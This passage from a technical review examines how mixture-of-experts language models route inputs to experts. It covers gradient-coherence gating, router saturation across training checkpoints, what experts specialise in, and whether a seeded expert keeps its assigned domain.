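Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, turned gradient conflict into a training signal for the gate. They score an assignment of examples to experts by how well the gradients within each expert agree. If pₘₖ is the probability that example m goes to expert k, and gₘ is that example's gradient, the coherence score is

$$\sum_k \frac{\big\lVert \sum_m p_{mk}\,g_m \big\rVert^2}{d_k}, \qquad d_k = \sum_m p_{mk}$$

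A tiny constant added to dₖ prevents division by zero. The sum inside the bars is longer when the gradients point the same way than when they oppose each other.

The score has to be divided by an expert's load dₖ, because otherwise it favours large experts whenever the tasks' gradients agree at all. For example, suppose there are 100 gradients of length 1, half from each of two tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the tasks. Without the division, a single expert for both tasks scores 7,500, while separate experts score 5,000 in total. With it, the scores are 75 and 100, which favours separate experts. In an ablation with the language model RoBERTa, average accuracy was 79.0 per cent without any coherence score, 79.4 with the unnormalised version and 79.9 with the normalised one.

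Li and colleagues also give an illustrative model of how a gate trained only on the task can collapse. Each expert's competence c grows in proportion to its share p of the inputs, and the gate moves inputs towards the more competent expert. For two experts,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \beta a\,(c_A-c_B), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(c_A-c_B) = \alpha\,(p_A-p_B)$$

where α, β and a are positive constants. If A starts with more than half of the inputs and is at least as competent as B, its share tends to 1. With all constants equal to 1, equal competence and a starting share of 75 per cent, A has at least 99 per cent by time 3.8.

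The model has no threshold like Kiselev's because nothing in it is forgotten and competence grows without limit. It also treats all inputs alike, so it describes routing collapse rather than the capture of one behaviour. Collapse did occur in practice in a RoBERTa model whose gate selected one expert per example. Training on the task loss alone concentrated routing on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with one run when the coherence score was used.

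The main experiments trained eight experts on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks, with four experts selected for each token. Purity here is the fraction of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its dominant task. These are averages for two frozen language models with trainable adapters as experts:

| Training signal for the gate | Variance of load | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
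| Task loss only | 0.031 | 0.44 | 75.9% |
| With a load-balancing loss | 0.008 | 0.44 | 75.7% |
| With a penalty on conflicting gradients | 0.001 | 0.42 | 74.4% |
| With the coherence score | 0.015 | 0.56 | 77.0% |

Load balancing made the use of the experts much more even but did not change their purity, so an even load is not evidence that a seeded module has kept its behaviour. The coherence score raised purity, although almost half of an average expert's gradients still came from tasks other than its main one. Grouping up to eight examples of the same task into each scored gradient also helped raise purity.

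### Do modules specialise without help?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial datasets for which the ideal division of labour among modules is known. Each dataset had 2 to 32 rules, such as particular weighted sums of two numbers. Each example followed one rule, and its input identified which one. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules.

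Networks in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned their own gate did only slightly better than networks without modules. Some of their modules went unused while others handled several rules. This imbalance grew worse with more rules, and it occurred even when the gate's only input was the rule. Random routing used all the modules equally but produced no specialisation.

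A perfect division of labour was therefore possible, but training did not produce it. Mittal and colleagues used one generic set of training settings and gates that blended all the modules, so better tuning or hard selection might change the result. They also never started a network with a good division and trained the gate from there, so they did not test whether seeding is enough.

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports similarly diffuse routing in trained models, both with and without a load-balancing loss. Adding a loss that matches tasks to experts produced a clear division of labour at about the same accuracy. If diffuse and divided routing predict equally well, the task loss does little to create a division or to restore one that has started to drift.

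Resource limits can push modules to specialise. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) connected two small recurrent networks, which process input over several steps, and showed each one its own handwritten digit. The pair had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so each network needed only one bit of information from its partner. Yet on two of three measures, the networks began to specialise in their own digit only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between them existed. On the third measure, specialisation rose more gradually and increased substantially below about 11 per cent.

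Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), also varied the task and the size of the modules. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because each digit then gave much information about the other. It was stronger when the modules received different sets of letters. The number of neurons mattered most when both modules received both inputs, and specialisation then appeared once a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. If each module received only its own input, the number of connections mattered most.

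Modules that fed a common output specialised more than modules that competed to give the answer, because competition often left one module recognising both digits and making all the decisions. Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. With many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate.

Most language models are far from meeting these conditions. Their experts and adapters add their outputs to a wide internal representation that all later layers can use, so the connections between modules are dense. A division between A and B is therefore less likely to arise by itself, though one created by seeding could still last.

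Limited capacity can also work against a seeded module. Spanish is more likely to stay in A if B is too small to learn both languages. But if A is too small to learn Spanish, a large error remains on every unlabelled Spanish story, and B can learn from it. The small module that Shilov and colleagues reserved for biology may have been close to this limit.

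## How early and how firmly does routing settle in large language models?

Even a loose division of labour among experts may settle early in training and then stay much the same. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved during training. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model of that name, defines a measure called router saturation. In each layer of OLMoE, the gate selects 8 of 64 experts for every token. If Sᵢ(t) is the set of k experts selected for token i at training step t, and T is the last step, then over N tokens

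$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_i(t)\cap S_i(T)|}{k}$$

A saturation of 100 per cent means every token already goes to its final experts, while random selection would give 12.5 per cent. After 5,000 steps, saturation on web text had reached about 60 per cent in the fastest layers, so nearly five of a token's eight experts were already the final ones. The paper gives these steps as 1 per cent of pretraining, but they are closer to 0.4 per cent of a run of about 1.2 million steps. The expert with the highest routing weight took longer to settle than the set of eight. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

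*FLAME-MoE* (2025) uses the same measure and also finds a sharp rise within the first few thousand steps. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, use a different one. They record each token's top expert and count how often it is the same as at the previous checkpoint. Their smallest models use 80 million parameters per token:

| Model | Compared with | Training elapsed | Agreement |
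|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, top 8 experts | Final checkpoint | 0.4% | up to about 60% |
| OLMoE, top 8 experts | Final checkpoint | 40% | up to about 80% |
| FLAME-MoE, selected experts | Final checkpoint | 50% | over 70% in most layers |
| Jha and colleagues, top expert | Previous checkpoint | 5% | about 2% (chance) |
| Jha and colleagues, top expert | Previous checkpoint | 10% | 60% |
| Jha and colleagues, top expert | Previous checkpoint | 100% | over 95% |

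The last figure is weaker evidence of settled routing than it looks, because agreement with the previous checkpoint is an easier test than agreement with the final one. These checkpoints are 200 steps apart in runs of about 4,000. If 5 per cent of tokens changed their top expert in each interval and none changed back, 40 per cent would have changed after ten intervals. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which would steady the routing by itself.

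Partway through the training run described in *OpenMoE* (2024), the developers cut the share of code in the data from about half to a fifth or less. They also switched from a mixed objective, which included filling in missing stretches of text, to plain next-token prediction. A given token went to almost the same experts before and after these changes. The published evidence consists of plots for two word fragments, "ed" and "an", with no overall percentage.

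### What keeps changing

An expert can keep receiving the same inputs while changing how it processes them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by how much they contribute to a layer's output on a given kind of text, and ranks experts by the total for their neurons. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE, the median rank correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. These small changes accumulated, and the correlation for neurons between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

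Neurons also reorganised when routing hardly changed. The researchers selected transitions between checkpoints in which at most 5 per cent of the load shifted between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On fresh text, 209 of 240 such transitions in OLMoE met both conditions again. The steady load makes a large reshuffling of tokens a less likely cause, although individual tokens may still have changed experts. In the Spanish example, module A could therefore keep receiving Spanish stories throughout training while the neurons that process them change. This internal change mostly ends with pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning.

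How evenly the router spreads tokens across experts is a separate question. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, treats tokens as players in a game who prefer good experts but avoid crowded ones. The first version of the paper estimated how strongly OLMoE's router avoided crowding, and reported three phases in which this strength rose early in training and later relaxed. The estimate was unsound. At step 25,000, adding 0.5 to all of the gate's scores raised it from 31.5 to 76.0, even though this doesn't change the routing. Mouzouni withdrew the influential three-phase claim in November 2026. Kiselev cites the phases as background, but his own model does not depend on them.

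In the corrected analysis of 14 checkpoints, a softmax temperature explains the average load at least as well as crowding does. This temperature describes how flat the average load is, given the gate's average scores. It fell from 0.95 to 0.90 by step 25,000 and then rose to 1.08 in the released model. The evenness of the actual assignments hardly changed after the first checkpoints. The measurements use only 673 tokens per checkpoint. They cover total load, so they do not show whether any particular kind of text moved to different experts.

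Routing can also loosen after holding steady for several epochs (passes through the training data). In the model studied in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the mutual information between an input's category and its expert rose quickly and then held steady. After the eighth epoch it fell in every layer with experts, then levelled off. Use of the experts became more even over the same period.

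### Tokens, syntax or topics

A seeded module can capture a behaviour only if the gate can treat that behaviour as a unit. Early studies found little sign that gates divide text by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found that Mixtral's experts handled most subject areas in nearly the same proportions, with only a slight difference for mathematics. Routing followed syntax more clearly, and indentation in code, for instance, always went to the same experts.

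OpenMoE's router assigned text to experts mainly by token. One expert specialised in "have", "has" and "had", and another in "can", "will" and "would", whatever the surrounding sentence was about. The router separated natural languages more clearly than topics. Simplified and traditional Chinese tended to go to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean to another. The developers attribute this to languages using different tokens. If so, writing in Spanish should be easier to keep in one module than writing detective fiction, which uses much the same words as other stories.

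Later work shows that routing also depends on context. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. The first layer sent the word to mostly the same experts in both cases, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE had not trained for long enough to develop this sensitivity to context. The OLMoE paper reports that routing in its model's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict, which itself depends on context, than on the token it has just read.

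OLMoE also routes some subjects to particular experts. In its first layer, the same expert was among the eight selected for nearly every token of scientific papers from one archive, while the model spread ordinary web text much more evenly across experts. How much experts specialise differs between model families. *DBES* (2026) gives Qwen models a specialisation score above 1.0, and DeepSeek and GLM models scores below 0.6.

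The newest studies look for specialisation in something narrower than a subject area. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe what each expert does, based on the 20 passages where that expert contributed most. A second language model then used the description to predict which other passages activated the expert. For most experts, these predictions had an F1 score above 0.8. Typical tasks were closing brackets in mathematical typesetting or completing chemical names. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks.

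They support this with a measure of how far an expert's preferred vocabulary differs from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 groups than when they sorted it into 10. But splitting groups more finely can never lower this measure, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert has many unrelated specialities. They broke each model's internal activations into thousands of interpretable features, found the 20 that best predicted the selection of each expert, and sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if the expert covered a single subject, and into about 17 if the features were random. The average was 10.8 groups in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b.

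Both results may be right, because an expert could have one prominent function and many minor ones. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by the few passages where it has the greatest effect, while Lasy and colleagues describe it by whatever predicts its selection.

The neurons specific to a subject are concentrated in a minority of experts, but none of those experts serves that subject alone. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* identifies the neurons that are important for one kind of text, such as medicine or code, and for no other kind tested. In OLMoE, about 11 of the 64 experts in a layer held 72 per cent of the neurons exclusive to a given kind. The gate also sent these experts a larger share of that kind of text, by 13.5 percentage points. A developer who wanted to delete a behaviour that had settled without seeding would therefore usually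 have to remove parts of many experts.

### Two explanations for early settling

The OpenMoE paper suggests that routing settles because it reinforces itself. Once an expert has learned to process a token, any other expert would do worse on it, and the higher loss would push the token back to the first expert. The paper infers this from the overlap between checkpoints and does not test it. The mechanism is plausible, since Ahrac and colleagues found that after 5,000 steps, OLMoE's experts already reacted more strongly to tokens with high router scores.

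But a gate would also settle early if training quickly produced a good division of the text among the experts and nothing later favoured a different one. Even a gate with frozen random weights would reach full saturation once the tokens' internal representations stopped changing, because it routes tokens by those representations. This would require no reinforcement. The change of data in OpenMoE does not show whether reinforcement is the cause either, because if the experts divide the text by token, the same division can remain a good one when the proportion of code falls.

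In Kiselev's model, the way a settled router divides inputs is not enough to tell whether the routing sustains itself. With a forgetting rate and temperature of 1, expert A gets 98 per cent of the inputs if the reinforcement is 4 and neither expert has an outside advantage. It gets the same share if the reinforcement is only 1.5, too weak to sustain a lead by itself, but A has an outside advantage of about 2.4.

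The source of A's advantage determines what happens if someone forces every input to B for a while and then lets the router choose again. If the advantage comes from outside, the inputs always return to A. If it comes from reinforcement, they return to A only if the forced period was shorter than about 0.67 units of time, or 336 updates with the step size of 0.002 used earlier. After a longer period, they stay with B.

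A similar experiment on a language model could start from several copies of one checkpoint, taken after routing has settled. In each copy, researchers would swap two equally common groups of tokens between two experts, train with the swap in place for a different length of time, and then let the gate route freely again. Swapping equally common groups would keep each expert's total load the same, so load balancing would not push the tokens back. If the tokens returned however long the swap lasted, this would suggest that the original experts suited them better. If they stayed after the longer swaps and the model predicted them just as well, the original division would have lasted because of the experts' earlier training. A return after a brief swap would fit both explanations, because the new experts would have had little time to learn.

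No experiment on a large language model seems to have moved chosen tokens in this way and then checked whether they returned. Xu and colleagues did something similar in a small model. They suppressed whole experts and most of them recovered, but they measured recovery by an expert's average probability and did not track the tokens it had lost.

*CIPHER-MoE* (2026) tested rerouting in much larger models, with more than 250 billion parameters. Each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens. Sending the surplus tokens to other suitable experts gave worse results than cancelling those assignments, even though it used more computation. The paper suggests that the rerouted tokens interfered with what the receiving experts had specialised in. This fits the first half of OpenMoE's explanation, that experts become poor substitutes for one another. The paper does not test the second half,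 because it rerouted only the surplus and did not track where those tokens went later.

Another approach is to test whether the settled division is a good one. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a method that freezes every expert and retrains only the last layer's gate, pushing it towards selections that give a lower loss on difficult tokens. If the model improves, the gate had settled on a division that was not the best available even for the existing experts. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because experts trained for a long time on one division come to fit it. That division may then look best with frozen experts even if a different early division would have worked equally well.

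### Experts that start with a domain

Developers can also assign domains to experts in advance. DEMix, which Cloud and colleagues compared with gradient routing, does this for the domains of the pretraining data, as *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) notes. Labels fix its routing, so it cannot show whether a trained gate would have kept a domain with its expert. FlexOlmo cannot show this either, since it combines separately trained experts without joint training.

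Branch-Train-MiX provides a better test. It trains copies of one model on separate domains, turns parts of them into experts, and then trains the combined model further with a learned gate. During this joint training, the gate can send mathematics to the expert that began with code, and good scores from the combined model would not reveal whether it had. Finding out would require measuring the share of each domain's tokens sent to its original expert, both at the start of joint training and at intervals, then switching off that expert at the end. Such evidence seems much scarcer than evidence about models trained without a seed.

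Tarun and colleagues found a lasting benefit for Swahili, but this only partly answers the question because they removed the routing bias after training, when neither the gate nor the experts could drift any further.

Mixtral may show the effect of the opposite starting point. Its experts probably began as copies of a single finished model, a method called upcycling. The OLMoE and OpenMoE papers both suggest that Mixtral's experts specialise so little because they all started with the same abilities. If that is right, how experts start can still affect how they divide the work after much further training, which would favour seeding. The comparison is loose, however, because Mixtral has 8 experts per layer where OLMoE has 64, and their training data also differed.

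Load balancing could undo a seeded division, depending on how much text it balances over at once. If four equally common domains, one of them Spanish stories, each start with their own expert, requiring equal use across a large mixed batch lets every expert keep its whole domain. Requiring equal use within each text instead sends three quarters of every Spanish story to the other experts, which then learn Spanish from it.

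This problem also occurs in models without a seed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which balancing over small batches removed specialisation, so that texts on different topics used the same experts. Lasy and colleagues give the same mechanism as one reason experts end up with unrelated specialities.

Balancing may matter less once routing has settled. OLMoE was fine-tuned to follow instructions without the load-balancing loss used earlier in training. Imbalance, as measured by that loss, hardly changed on the fine-tuning data (from 12.22 to 12.16), although it rose on computer code (from 13.85 to 14.85). The model also did slightly better on average than a version fine-tuned with the loss. This suggests balancing a seeded model while its experts form and relaxing the rule afterwards. However, fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, and whether individual tokens kept their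 experts cannot be inferred from the loads.
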